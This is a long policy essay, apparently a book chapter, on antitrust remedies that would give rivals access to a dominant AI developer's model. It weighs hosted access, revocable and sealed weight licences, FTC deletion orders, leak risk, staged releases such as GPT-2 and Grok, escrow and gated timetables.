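In June 2025, with less than a week's notice, Anthropic cut most of the direct access that Windsurf, a maker of programming tools, had to its Claude models. News outlets had reported that OpenAI was about to buy Windsurf, and Anthropic co-founder Jared Kaplan said it would be odd to sell Claude to OpenAI. Windsurf found some Claude capacity through other hosts, and its users could connect their own Anthropic accounts. Cognition bought Windsurf instead in July, and Anthropic restored its direct access.

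Anthropic had an understandable reason not to supply a leading competitor, and other good models were available. A monopolist under an access order shouldn't have the same freedom, because a rival becomes most threatening when a larger company is about to invest in it. The order could require access to continue during a takeover while the authority decides whether the new owner qualifies. The monopolist would then have to serve a powerful competitor for a few months, a modest burden justified by protecting smaller rivals from losing access when they most need investors.

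A monopolist can also benefit from the power to cut rivals off without using it. A rival that depends on the monopolist's goodwill may avoid launching a competing product or giving evidence to the authority. A monitor would see no violation, because the monopolist would not have cut anyone off.

### When the authority holds the switch

Unlike a developer, an authority gains no customers when the developer's rival fails, so it has less reason to cut the rival off unfairly. It may still act hastily or for political reasons. Lutnick's June letter did not explain the security concern in detail. Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, later told Congress that other agencies had not reviewed the controls and that the law didn't require them to (S&P Global, 2026). Rozenshtein thought the legal basis was plausible but criticised the lack of standards and wanted Congress to set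 a proper procedure.

*The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (Center for American Progress, 2026) warns that a president could block one company's model and approve a competitor's, perhaps one in which the president's family had invested. It proposes mandatory disclosure and review by the courts. The administration has also kept its framework for vetting new models secret. In October, Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026) still listed which models the framework covers as unknown to outsiders.

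Competitors can also influence an authority. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, passed his researchers' findings about Fable 5 to the government, according to Reddie. Amazon had invested heavily in Anthropic and had little reason to hurt it, but a monopolist ordered to share its model would have a strong incentive to report its rivals' customers as dangerous. The authority should test such reports before acting on them, unless the danger is immediate.

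Uncertainty about an authority's intentions can also deter customers. *Trump's AI export strategy runs into Trump's export controls* (Axios, 2026) cites an industry source who said foreign customers would be slower to commit to American AI if they thought Washington could turn it off. Published grounds for revoking access would reassure them more than a promise to revoke it rarely.

An order could split the power to suspend access between the model's owner and the authority. The owner could suspend a rival for up to 72 hours if it had evidence of a serious security problem, and would have to notify the monitor immediately. Only the authority could extend the suspension, with written reasons that the rival could challenge in court. If the evidence turned out to be worthless, the owner should have to compensate the rival for lost sales only if it had acted in bad faith or carelessly, because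 liability for any mistake might make it hesitate to suspend a real attacker.

The host would also need to know its customers well enough to cut off only those it was ordered to. Lutnick's order covered foreign nationals, but American users lost access too because Anthropic couldn't tell the two groups apart in time. Under an access remedy, each rival could have its own keys, usage records and named contact, so a court could withdraw access from one company that broke the rules without affecting the others. Checking a rival's millions of users individually would be more expensive, and many would object to showing a passport to use a tutoring app.

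Even a carefully written order would protect rivals only from the monopolist and from the authority that issued the order. If a competition court had required Anthropic to supply Legion, the Commerce Department's letter would presumably still have stopped the service on June 12, at least until a judge resolved the conflict.

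## Licensing weights to named firms with a right to revoke

A court could order the monopolist to license its model's weights to named firms. These rivals could then run the model on their own computers, without worrying about slow answers or about a competitor reading their customers' questions. The court could end a licence if a firm broke the terms or an appeal court overturned the order. A letter would be enough to end the licence, but the rival would still have the weights and might have copied them to dozens of machines.

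### From grant to revocation

Suppose a court grants such a licence to a company that makes software for hospitals. The licence would let the company run the model in its products, fine-tune it and compress it. The company could not pass the weights to anyone except an approved cloud provider, and the licence would end if another firm bought the company, unless the court approved the buyer. The company should also have to promise the court that it will obey these terms. The court could then punish a violation as contempt instead of leaving the monopolist to sue for breach of contract.

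Security duties would apply before the company received the weights. The most useful duty is probably to keep a register of every copy, including backups, test versions and fine-tuned models, because a company that has lost track of its copies can't delete them all. The licence could also limit how many employees have access to the weights and require background checks. Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *AI Security Priorities*, recommend vetting these employees again periodically, since their finances or foreign contacts may change.

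An auditor would then check whether the company was keeping its promises. Gekker and colleagues warn that regulators and companies still lack practical ways to verify compliance with AI security standards. They favour continuous checks over occasional ones, and cite the American nuclear regulator, which keeps at least two inspectors at every operating reactor. Some of these researchers work for Irregular, a firm that sells security assessments, so they have an interest in more auditing. But a yearly visit seems too infrequent for a file that someone can copy in half an hour. The researchers also suggest deadlines that a licence could adopt, such as two weeks to fix an urgent weakness and four weeks for a high-priority one.

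The notice period should depend on why the licence is ending. If the company let the weights leak, the court should suspend its licence the same day. If it missed an audit, it might get 30 days to fix the problem. If an appeal court overturned the order, the company might get six months to switch to another model, because it would have done nothing wrong and the hospitals it serves would still need working software. During those months it would have to pay the monopolist a royalty and take on no new customers.

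When the notice runs out, the company loses its right to use the model, but its copies still have to be removed. The company would delete every copy listed on its register and have its cloud provider do the same. If its backups were encrypted, it could make them unreadable by destroying the keys, without having to find each backup. An executive would swear that the deletion was complete, and the monitor would compare the register with storage records and inspect some machines. These steps can't prove that no copy is left, because an employee could have copied the file to a portable drive in the first week.

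### Orders to delete algorithms

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has some experience making companies delete AI models. Everalbum, which ran a photo storage app called Ever, used people's photos to develop face recognition. The FTC's *Agreement Containing Consent Order*, which became final in May 2021, gave the company 90 days to delete any model or algorithm developed "in whole or in part" with biometric data from the app's users. The company had to swear under penalty of perjury that it had done so. If another law or a court required it to keep something, it had to explain what and why, and confirm the deletion within 30 days after that requirement ended. The order lasts at least 20 years and lets the FTC demand records, interview willing employees and pose as a customer.

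A licence for model weights could copy most of these terms. The exception for evidence would need to change, because it would let a rival that challenged the revocation of its licence keep a working model until the lawsuit ended. The monitor could hold the evidence copy instead.

The FTC obtained a similar order against WW, formerly Weight Watchers, over Kurbo, its weight-loss app for children. A court approved it on March 3, 2022, according to the FTC. The order, quoted in *FTC Takes Action Against Company for Collecting Children's Personal Information* (2022), again covers models built "in whole or in part" on the data and gives the company 90 days to comply.

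Rite Aid, a pharmacy chain, used face recognition to look for shoplifters, and its employees sometimes accused innocent customers. An FTC order announced in December 2023 required Rite Aid to delete the images and any algorithms built on them, and to direct third parties to do the same. According to HIPAA Journal, Rite Aid had 45 days to delete its own photos and videos and 60 days to identify and instruct the third parties. A licence for weights would similarly need to require the licensee to tell its cloud providers and contractors to delete their copies. It should also require proof of deletion from them, since they might not comply.

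Little is known about whether companies comply. The FTC did not normally publish compliance reports unless someone requested them, but it agreed to publish Everalbum's, according to the World Privacy Forum's *FTC agrees to make compliance report public in face recognition-related case*. Everalbum, now called Paravision, filed the report in May 2022. Its only sentence on deletion says that the company submitted the required statements on time. The report describes no outside inspection, though it attaches about 30 signed receipts from people who had received a copy of the order. The company also said it had deleted the data and algorithms before the order became final, according to Biometric Update's *FTC to publish compliance report on biometric privacy settlement with Paravision*. That may well be true, but the only public evidence is the company's own statement. There seems to be no public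 account of how WW or Rite Aid complied.

A more recent case shows how long a recipient can keep what it was given when nobody checks. In 2014 the dating site OkCupid gave about 3 million user photos to Clarifai, which used them to train face recognition and kept them for twelve years. The FTC settled with OkCupid in March 2026 without requiring anyone to delete anything. The Next Web's *Clarifai says it deleted 3 million OkCupid user photos* reported that Clarifai, which the FTC had not accused of wrongdoing, certified on April 7 that it had deleted the photos. Nine days later Clarifai told a congresswoman's office that it had also deleted the models trained on them, according to The Star's *AI company deleted OKCupid user photos, data after FTC scrutiny* (2026).

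The FTC may order fewer deletions in future. *US FTC could be headed away from data-deletion remedies* (Hughes and Whitford, 2026) reported that one of its commissioners, Mark Meador, said in March 2026 that people see them as "more extreme measures". An antitrust court could still write a duty to delete into a licence, but it should do so before the weights are delivered, because the FTC's cases are a weak precedent for adding the duty later. Everalbum and WW had allegedly broken the law in collecting or using the data, whereas a rival with a court-ordered licence would have received the weights lawfully. A judge might think it unfair to destroy the rival's work unless the rival had agreed to that risk.

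### Models built from the weights

Suppose the hospital software company has spent a year fine-tuning the licensed model. If the fine-tuning changed the weights themselves, the company now has a modified copy of the monopolist's model that works without the original. Revoking the license would achieve almost nothing if the company kept this copy, so the company would have to delete it.

If the company instead trained only a small add-on, like those used in hosted fine-tuning, it could safely keep the add-on, its training examples and its tests after revocation. A licence that encouraged add-ons would reduce what the company loses when the licence is revoked, though changing all the weights works better for some tasks.

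A separate model that the company trained on the licensed model's answers is a harder case. It contains none of the monopolist's weights, but the FTC's phrase "in whole or in part" would cover it. Taken literally, the phrase would also cover a large model that got 1% of its training examples from the licensed one. Washington Legal Foundation (2021) similarly questioned how far the Everalbum order reached, including whether it destroyed the company's intellectual property rights or only its use of them.

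A licence could extend revocation to every model that started from the licensed weights, plus any model with more than, say, a tenth of its training examples generated by the licensed model. The threshold would be arbitrary, but the company would know it before investing. The court could waive the rule on training examples for a company that lost its licence only because an appeal succeeded. The monopolist would then face a new competitor it had been wrongly forced to help, so it would probably want compensation.

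### The chance of a leak

A right to revoke is worth little after a leak, because the licence binds only the firms that signed it. Let r be the chance that a holder leaks the weights in a given year. If leaks are independent of one another, the chance of at least one leak among n holders over t years is:

1 − (1 − r)^(nt)

Nobody knows r, the chance that a given firm leaks the weights in a given year. If it were 2%, to take an illustrative figure, the chance of at least one leak over five years would be about 26% with three holders and 64% with ten. Over one year, those figures fall to about 6% and 18%, so a short licence is much safer. Keeping the five-year risk for ten holders below 10% would require an r of about 0.2%, or one leak for every 475 years that a firm holds the weights.

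The monopolist could also leak its own model. At the same 2% annual risk, it has almost a 10% chance of doing so over five years without any licence. Adding three licensees raises the total chance of a leak to about 33%, so the court should attribute only about 24 percentage points to the remedy.

A licence is still much safer than publication on these numbers. In the earlier worked example, publishing a model with an 8% chance of being dangerous carried an expected harm of 4.8 units over two years. With ten licensees, the chance of a leak in that time is about 33%, so the expected harm would be at most 1.6 units. With three licensees, it would be about 0.5.

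The formula's independence assumption is doubtful because companies often share suppliers. In October 2026 hackers broke into Fireworks AI, which provides AI systems and tools to more than 10,000 customers. The hackers stole billing information and secrets that give access to other systems, according to Greig (2026), in *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches*. Later that month, attackers broke into a cloud provider that Fireworks used and from there reached Fireworks's development machines. They obtained incomplete model weights belonging to a few customers, according to Yang (2026), in *Fireworks AI更新安全事件通报*, a Chinese news report.

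Suppose ten licensees all keep their weights with one provider, and the only danger is a 2% yearly chance of a breach there. Either all ten copies leak or none do, so the five-year risk of a leak is about 10% instead of 64%. If half of each licensee's 2% risk comes from the shared provider and half from its own staff and systems, the five-year risk is about 42%.

Sharing a provider can therefore make a leak less likely, even though the usual advice is to avoid a single point of failure. That advice assumes that ten failures are much worse than one, but with weights, one leak does nearly all the damage. But a provider that holds ten companies' models is also a more tempting target. If the provider added its own 3% yearly risk of a leak to the 2% at each company, the five-year risk of at least one leak among ten licensees would rise to about 69%.

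### Leaks so far

In February 2023 Meta offered its LLaMA language models to researchers who applied for access and agreed not to use them commercially. About a week later, someone posted a link to the weights on the message board 4chan. Meta asked websites to take down copies, but people could still find the models easily. At an r of 2%, there would have to be about 1,800 holders for a leak within a week to be as likely as not. So either Meta had approved a great many people quickly, or the risk per person was far above 2%. The second seems likely, since a researcher who had filled in a form had much less to lose than a company with a valuable licence.

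In January 2024 an anonymous user uploaded a surprisingly good model called Miqu to Hugging Face. Arthur Mensch, chief executive of the French developer Mistral, confirmed that it was a compressed copy of an older Mistral model, leaked by an employee of an early customer. He made little effort to get the file back, and left a note on its page suggesting that the uploader credit Mistral. The copy carried a watermark, a hidden mark that can help to identify a file's source. A court could require a different watermark in each licensee's copy, so that every firm knew a leak might be traced to it, but a watermark can't bring back a leaked file.

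Neither leak seems to have involved hackers breaking into the developer's systems, which may be why the *International AI Safety Report 2026* could still state that there was no confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights as of December 2025. It also found that some developers had promised to protect their weights against criminal gangs and insiders, while others had made no public promises. A monopolist in the second group shouldn't be able to keep rivals out by demanding security it doesn't have itself.

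In 2024 the research organisation RAND proposed 167 measures for protecting weights, according to *Model-Native Computing Architecture* (2026). *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) suggests keeping a model's weights in few places, and warns that security against the most capable states could take many years to achieve. Such security is also hard to test, since Gekker and colleagues found that no commercial service can fully imitate an attack by one of these states.

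A licence can therefore realistically require firms to protect the weights against criminals and dishonest employees. If the court mainly fears theft by a foreign intelligence service, it should probably prefer hosted access, because each licensee gives that service another place to try to steal the weights.

### Sealed licences

Under a sealed licence, the rival receives the weights in encrypted form and can use them only on approved hardware. The rival installs servers whose chips have a protected area, called a trusted execution environment, that the rest of the server can't read. When a server starts, the hardware takes a digital fingerprint of the software in that area and signs it with a secret key built into the chip. Engineers call this step attestation and the whole approach confidential computing.

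A key-keeper, which could be the monitor, checks the signature and the fingerprint and confirms that the licence is still in force. It then sends the decryption key in a form that only the protected area can open. The chips decrypt the weights there and run the model as usual.

The key might expire after 24 hours. A key is only a number and can't stop working by itself, so the approved software has to erase it on schedule and request another. The software also needs a clock that the rival can't turn back. To revoke the licence, the key-keeper refuses the next request. Within a day, neither the rival nor anyone who stole a copy of the file can read it. If the rival had to do its fine-tuning inside the protected area, its modified versions would stop working too.

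Shorter periods make revocation faster but also make the product more fragile, since a one-day outage at the key-keeper could shut down software in every hospital that uses it. The key-keeper can also cut rivals off, so the court shouldn't give the job to the monopolist. Gekker and colleagues point out that in existing systems the hardware vendor manages the keys by default, and it may have its own commercial interests.

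Google already sells something similar. Nvidia announced that customers can run Google's Gemini models in their own data centres through Google Distributed Cloud, on Nvidia's Blackwell chips. Google Cloud aims the service at organisations that must keep their data on site for legal or practical reasons. According to IT-Online, the hardware hides the customer's questions and fine-tuning data, and protects sensitive code in the Gemini models from unauthorised access.

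A sealed licence could therefore solve the privacy problem with hosted access, because a rival's questions would never reach the monopolist's computers. But licensing to rivals is riskier than licensing to Gemini's customers, because a competing AI company might gain a great deal from extracting the weights, while a hospital or government department has little reason to do so.

### How a seal can fail

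Confidential computing works best against remote hackers and curious staff at a cloud company. Nvidia describes its version as protection even against the people who operate the servers. But a rival with a sealed licence owns the servers and can take them apart. In October 2025 academic researchers demonstrated TEE.fail, an attack that extracted secret keys from Intel's and AMD's protected environments with equipment costing less than $1,000. It also undermined the protection on Nvidia's AI chips. The attack required physical access to the machine, and the chip makers don't promise to defend against physical attacks.

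Software is another weakness. Gekker and colleagues warn that even the most advanced systems depend on dozens of components, and that a flaw in any one can expose the weights. No common standard exists for checking attestations from different makers' chips. Sealed fine-tuning is also less mature, because most work so far has been on running models.

A seal may also fail to protect the rival. *Tessera* (2026), a design for smaller devices, keeps weights encrypted until the chip uses them, but it can't detect changes to the encrypted data. Someone with physical access to the memory could make the model less accurate unnoticed, which would worry a hospital more than theft of the weights.

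Engineers have proposed more secure hardware. Gekker and colleagues describe a secure weight module, a tamper-resistant device that would store the weights, run the model internally and release only the answers. They think it is probably several years from production. *Model-Native Computing Architecture* discusses the more extreme option of building the weights permanently into a chip. A court could then order a rival to return the chips like any other equipment, but nobody could update the model on them. Neither design would stop a rival from training an imitation on the model's answers.

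| | Ordinary licence | Sealed licence |
|---|---|---|
| Inspect | The rival can examine every weight and study how the model works inside | The rival sees the answers and any measurements the approved software allows |
| Modify | It can fine-tune, compress or merge the model, and remove its safeguards | It can make only the changes that the approved software permits |
| Run | It can use any suitable computer | It needs approved chips and regular new keys |
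| Keep lawfully after revocation | Add-ons, training examples, its own software and, if the licence allows, saved answers | The same, if the approved software lets it export its add-ons |
| Keep by cheating | A working model | An unreadable file, unless it broke the seal while it had the key |

An ordinary licence suits a rival that wants to study the model or rebuild it for a different kind of computer. A sealed licence should be enough for most other rivals, and would let the court license more of them. If sealing reduced r, the yearly chance of a leak from each holder, from 2% to 0.5%, ten holders would have about a 22% chance of a leak over five years, slightly lower than the chance with three holders of ordinary licences.

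The court should still require a rival to delete the encrypted file when its licence ends. If every rival received the same encrypted file, a key stolen from one of them would open all the copies, including any kept by a company that had lost its licence years earlier. Encrypting each copy with a different key would prevent this, but a rival that had secretly extracted its own key could still run the model if it kept the file.

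## Obligations that take effect in stages

A licence gives a rival the weights on the day it takes effect. A court could instead begin with something easy to withdraw, such as hosted access, and widen the obligation in steps, each depending on a date or a test. Project managers call the decision before each step a gate.

Imposing obligations in stages gives the court time to learn, but it doesn't make the last stage reversible. If the last stage is publishing the model's weights, the plan's safety depends on whether the court is willing to refuse to order it at that point.

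### GPT-2's nine months

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model with 1.5 billion weights, but withheld it for fear that people would use it to produce deceptive, biased or abusive text on a large scale. OpenAI called the decision an experiment in *Better language models and their implications* (2019) and admitted that other researchers could reproduce the model. It published a much smaller version immediately and larger ones over the next nine months.

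| 2019 | Version published | What OpenAI reported |
|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million weights | The full model could help people write fake news, spam and abuse |
| May | 355 million weights | Many others could already train a model about this good |
| August | 774 million weights | More than five groups had replicated GPT-2, and 72% of one group of readers found its news articles credible, against 83% for real ones |
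| November | 1.5 billion weights | Readers found the text only slightly more credible than before, and there was no strong evidence of misuse |

Between stages, OpenAI gave outside researchers private access to the larger versions. Its *GPT-2 6-month follow-up* named four partner organisations and warned that their findings, or misuse of the August version, could still stop the last release.

OpenAI published the full GPT-2 model despite some worrying findings. Researchers at the Middlebury Institute had fine-tuned GPT-2 to write propaganda for four ideologies, including white supremacy and jihadist Islamism. OpenAI's own detector recognised about 95% of the full model's text, but the company had suggested in August that a detector in real use would probably need at least 99.9% accuracy.

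OpenAI's *GPT-2 1.5B release* gave readers' credibility scores as one reason for releasing the full model. That model scored 6.91 out of 10, barely above the August version's 6.72 but well above the May version's 6.07. If a developer compares each version only with the one before, a large total increase can look like a series of small ones. A court should compare each step with what was public before its order took effect.

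OpenAI also said it kept to its plan, even though others had released larger models since August, to give the field a complete example of a staged release. Keeping to the plan did no obvious harm with GPT-2, but completing an example would be a bad reason to publish a dangerous model. A court that had announced a publication date would face similar pressure to keep to it, from rivals who had hired staff and raised money because they expected the release. The court could reduce this pressure by announcing a hearing date instead.

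By November, refusing to release the full model would have achieved little. *OpenGPT-2*, by Gokaslan, Cohen and colleagues, described how two master's students with no experience in language modelling replicated it for about $50,000 of computing time and published the weights before OpenAI did. A monopolist's model should be harder to replicate, so a court would probably have more time, but the weights could still leak before the court's planned release. Stability AI first offered its image generator Stable Diffusion as a hosted service, and the weights leaked 12 days later, according to *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023).

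OpenAI published weights at each stage of GPT-2's release, so it could cancel the release of the next size but couldn't withdraw any version it had already published. A court that starts with hosted access can reverse course for longer, because the early stages don't release any weights.

OpenAI chose its own partners and judged the evidence itself. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) suggests that a neutral "staged release board" could decide who gets early access. Testers would then have less reason to fear losing access over an unflattering report. A monopolist under a court order would have even more reason than OpenAI to favour testers who suit it, so it shouldn't choose them itself.

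### Late releases and old models

An order could require the monopolist to publish a particular model after, say, two years. The court could cancel this requirement at any time before publication. During the delay, an appeals court could rule, and software companies could use the hosted model to find and fix weaknesses in their products. But the court would learn nothing from the delay unless someone used the time to test the model.

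An order could also cover only older models, for example by requiring the firm to publish each model's weights a year after its successor goes on sale. Each release would be permanent, but the court could still end the duty for later models. Open models have recently trailed closed ones by about three to eight months, so releasing the weights of a closed model that has been out for more than a year would usually add little danger and little competition. It would add more of both if the monopolist were unusually far ahead.

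Elon Musk's company xAI, now called SpaceXAI, has voluntarily followed a policy like this, with mixed results. It published its Grok-1 model in March 2024 under the Apache 2.0 licence. Willison (2024) noted in *Grok-1 code and model weights release* that the model was a 318-gigabyte download and would probably need very expensive hardware. In August 2025 xAI published Grok 2, a model it had used in 2024, and Musk promised that Grok 3 would follow in about six months (The Decoder, *xAI has released Grok 2 as an open model*).

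The six months ran out in February 2026. That month, Musk answered "Yes" when someone asked whether Grok 3 would become open source, according to TechBriefly's *Elon Musk confirms xAI will open source Grok 3 model* (2026). In July, 0dev's *Community questions Elon Musk's missed timeline for open-sourcing Grok 3* still described the model as proprietary. By September the company had withdrawn Grok 3 from service, according to *xAI models*, a list that draws on the company's release notes. Its flagship by then was Grok 4.6, which SiliconANGLE's *SpaceXAI releases flagship Grok 4.6 model with advanced reasoning capabilities* (2026) covered in August.

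As of early December 2026, there is no sign that the company has published Grok 3's weights. It did release some software, including the recommendation algorithm for the social network X in January and later the code of its programming tool Grok Build, but neither is a substitute for the model. Willison presumed that the Grok Build release was an attempt to regain users' trust after a privacy complaint. Musk broke no law by missing his date, but if a company is this slow to give away a model it no longer sells, a court should expect worse from a monopolist that would lose something by complying.

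Grok 2 also shows that an old model may do little to help rivals. About a year after its release, the Hugging Face page for xAI's *Grok 2* showed 7,813 downloads in a month and seven fine-tuned versions, and none of the hosting companies connected to the site offered the model. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, released the same month, has had almost 400 times as many monthly downloads.

Age is only part of the explanation. Grok 2 is a 500-gigabyte file that needs eight high-end graphics chips, and its licence forbids using it to develop or train other large AI models. An order to publish old models would therefore have to specify the licence. It would also have to define a model by something firmer than its name, since Musk called the August release Grok 2.5 but it is listed as Grok 2 on the download page. The date when customers first paid to use a model would be harder to dispute.

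### Weights in escrow

Businesses that depend on a small software supplier sometimes make it put its source code in escrow, which means a neutral agent holds the code and hands it over if the supplier goes bankrupt. A court could order a monopolist to put its weights in escrow while it provides hosted access. The agent would release them if a trigger occurred, such as the monopolist cutting off rivals without permission.

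Escrow could make hosted access more attractive to investors, because a monopolist that sabotaged the service would lose control of the model. The agent would have to check that the deposited model runs and matches the one on sale, and replace the deposit whenever the monopolist released a new version. The deposited copy would also give thieves another target. The court could reduce the risk of theft by giving the agent an encrypted file and the monitor the key, so that neither could use the model alone.

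As long as the agent holds the only extra copy of the weights, the court can have it deleted, so the deposit is the last step the court can undo. What happens after that depends on who receives the weights. If a few rivals have lost their supply, the agent should give them sealed copies, which the court could later disable by withholding the keys. Publishing the weights would be disproportionate in that case.

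The order should exclude government-required shutdowns from the events that trigger release. If the agent had to release the weights whenever the service was down for 14 days, Fable 5's nineteen-day shutdown would have triggered the release of a model that officials were trying to restrict. A judge should also confirm that the trigger has occurred before the agent does anything.

### A second remedy if the first fails

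In March 2025 the US government proposed that the Google search judgment require Google to sell its Chrome browser promptly but let it keep Android, its phone operating system, as long as it stopped using Android to favour its own search engine (U.S. Department of Justice, *Executive Summary of Plaintiffs' Revised Proposed Final Judgment*, 2025, and attached draft order).

After at least five years, the plaintiffs could have tried to prove that, more likely than not, competition had not substantially increased in search, search text ads or both. If they succeeded, Google would have had to sell Android unless it could prove to the same standard that owning Android had not significantly contributed to the problem.

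The court could have changed its mind about the second remedy until the sale closed. If that remedy were instead to publish a model's weights, the court would have until the upload.

A conditional remedy gives the monopolist a reason to make the milder remedy work, but it may also give rivals a reason to let it fail. A start-up that expects free weights if competition hasn't improved by year five may put off expensive investments in year four, or play down its progress when the court asks. The monopolist might help one weak rival just enough to pass the test.

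The draft made such manoeuvres easier by not defining a "substantial increase in competition". It was much more precise about when Google could ask to end the judgment early. Google would have needed to comply fully for five years, and its competitors would have needed a combined share of more than 50% of US search, not counting searches they answered with Google's results. An AI order could use a similar measure as a trigger. The measure should exclude customers whom a rival serves with the monopolist's own model, or the court might count rivals that still depend on the monopolist as evidence of competition.

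Judge Mehta rejected both the immediate sale of Chrome and the conditional sale of Android, writing that the Android proposal suffered "from similar legal infirmities", as quoted in Reason's *Trump and Biden Tried To Break Up Google. Now They've Both Failed* (2025). According to MLex, he thought the plaintiffs had overreached because Google had not used either product to carry out its illegal restraints. The California Lawyers Association explains that structural remedies require stricter proof that the illegal conduct caused the monopoly, and that Google's better search engine was also an important cause.

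Making a remedy conditional therefore doesn't seem to lower the standard of proof. A conditional order to publish weights could face the same objection if a judge regarded publication as structural. The plaintiffs might do better to leave publication out of the original order and ask for it later under *United Shoe*, once they could show that the first remedy had failed. In its draft, the government tried to make such requests easier by letting the plaintiffs change the judgment without showing that circumstances had changed. A condition written in advance gives everyone more warning, but the court must then settle part of the argument years before it has the evidence.

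### A timetable with four gates

Suppose a court issues a six-year order against an AI monopolist and wants the option of eventually requiring it to publish its model weights. The court could use the following timetable, which counts months from the judgment.

| Stage and earliest start | Evidence required | Who decides | If evidence is missing | During an appeal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hosted queries, month 3 | Separate keys and usage records for each rival; working misuse filters | Monitor | Start on time with a low usage limit | Continue |
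| Hosted fine-tuning, month 9 | Six months of misuse records; tests of whether fine-tuning weakens the safeguards | Monitor, with a quick appeal to the judge | Start with a few vetted rivals | Continue unless the owner shows a specific harm |
| Sealed licences, month 18 | A security audit of each rival; physical attacks on the sealed hardware; tests of the model without safeguards | Judge, advised by security experts | Keep the rival on hosted access | Wait for the ruling |
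| Publication, month 36 | Outside tests of the model after harmful retraining; a comparison with models already public; proof that rivals still need the weights | Judge, after a public hearing | Don't publish | Wait until every appeal is over |

When evidence is missing, whether the next stage should go ahead depends on how hard that stage is to undo. The host can switch off both hosted services within minutes, so the first two stages shouldn't wait for a late report. The court should require proof before it moves to sealed licences, because that is the last stage it can realistically reverse, and only if no rival has broken the seal.

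A rule against releasing the model's weights without evidence that release is safe would reward a monopolist for hiding its test results. The court could fine the company for each day of delay, send in outside testers, or cut the price of hosted access until the company cooperates. The court shouldn't order the weights released as a punishment, because the public would bear the risk.

The same reasoning applies to the appeal column. If the monopolist won its appeal in month 15, it could end both hosted services at once. The court could require 45 days' notice before the first sealed copy leaves, as Judge Mehta did for Google's data, so that the monopolist could ask for a stay based on a named recipient and a finished security report. The monopolist should also have a separate appeal against the decision to publish, since that decision would depend on evidence that didn't exist at the original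 trial.

### What the tests can prove

The publication gate can be no more reliable than its tests. Zhang quotes David Krueger, a professor of machine learning, who told Canada's House of Commons in February 2026 that current tests can show an AI system is dangerous but "cannot show that it is safe". That month, Anthropic acknowledged that even after extensive testing, it could not confidently rule out that Claude Opus 4.6 would help "moderately-resourced state programs" develop weapons of mass destruction. It expected that ruling out the next level of danger might soon be impossible.

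If the court demands proof of safety, it will probably never order the release of a leading model's weights, but if it requires only that nobody has proved danger, a careless tester could let almost any model through. The same doubt should also count more against publishing weights than against offering hosted access. Anthropic could reasonably offer Opus 4.6 as a hosted service because it could withdraw the model if it proved dangerous, but the same test results would be a weak basis for publishing the weights.

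A pass-or-fail result can also hide a narrow margin. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b stayed below the company's danger threshold, but Zhang reports that it scored only 1.2 percentage points below one of OpenAI's leading closed models on a test of practical biology knowledge. Zhang also reports that the best models came within five points of OpenAI's estimate for human experts. OpenAI concluded in its study that the release could add new biological risks. The judge should see the scores and their uncertainty as well as whether the model passed.

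Tests can also assume the wrong attacker. Zhang wants developers to state in advance how skilled, well funded, well organised and patient an attacker they have in mind. At the hosted gate, testers can assume that the attacker has to get past filters and may lose the account, but at the publication gate they should assume someone who has removed every safeguard and can keep trying for years. A monopolist that reused its hosted tests at the publication gate would mostly be measuring filters that this attacker has already removed.

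Repeating the same test at several stages may add little protection. Suppose a test catches half of all dangerous models. Three independent tests of this kind would catch 87.5%, but three rounds of the same test might still catch only half, because each round could miss the same models. If each round also has an independent 10% chance of wrongly stopping a safe model, only about 73% of safe models would pass all three. The court should therefore pay for different kinds of tests, preferably run by different people, and let a rival quickly challenge a failed result.

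### Running out of time

Each gate gives the monopolist another chance to stall. If every gate in the timetable slipped by ten months, publication would be due in month 76, four months after the order expired. Microsoft's protocol documentation ran years late, so ten months is not a pessimistic assumption. The Android condition would have had a similar problem under the judgment Mehta signed. The government proposed a five-year wait within a ten-year judgment, but Mehta's judgment lasts only six years, which would have left one year to prove that competition had failed and complete the sale.

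New models make this worse. If each one had to start with hosted queries and take 33 months to reach publication, any model that rivals first received after month 39 would never be published. The monopolist could also hold back its best model until then.

Delay is risky even if the order lasts long enough. The market might tip during the three years before publication, and by then the published model might be of as little use to rivals as Grok 2. The court could shorten the timetable by preparing for several gates at once, for example by testing the sealed hardware while rivals are still using the hosted service. Every safety test would still have to be run, and *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* notes that research on a model's social effects generally takes weeks or months and sometimes years.

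The expiry problem is easier to fix. The order could extend its term by one day for every day of delay the monopolist causes, with the monitor keeping count. The monopolist then couldn't use up the term by stalling, and the plaintiffs wouldn't have to go back to court for an extension, as the states did with Microsoft. Delays that are nobody's fault, such as a slow appeal or a test that takes longer than expected, should also extend the term, but only up to a limit, so that the order still ends.
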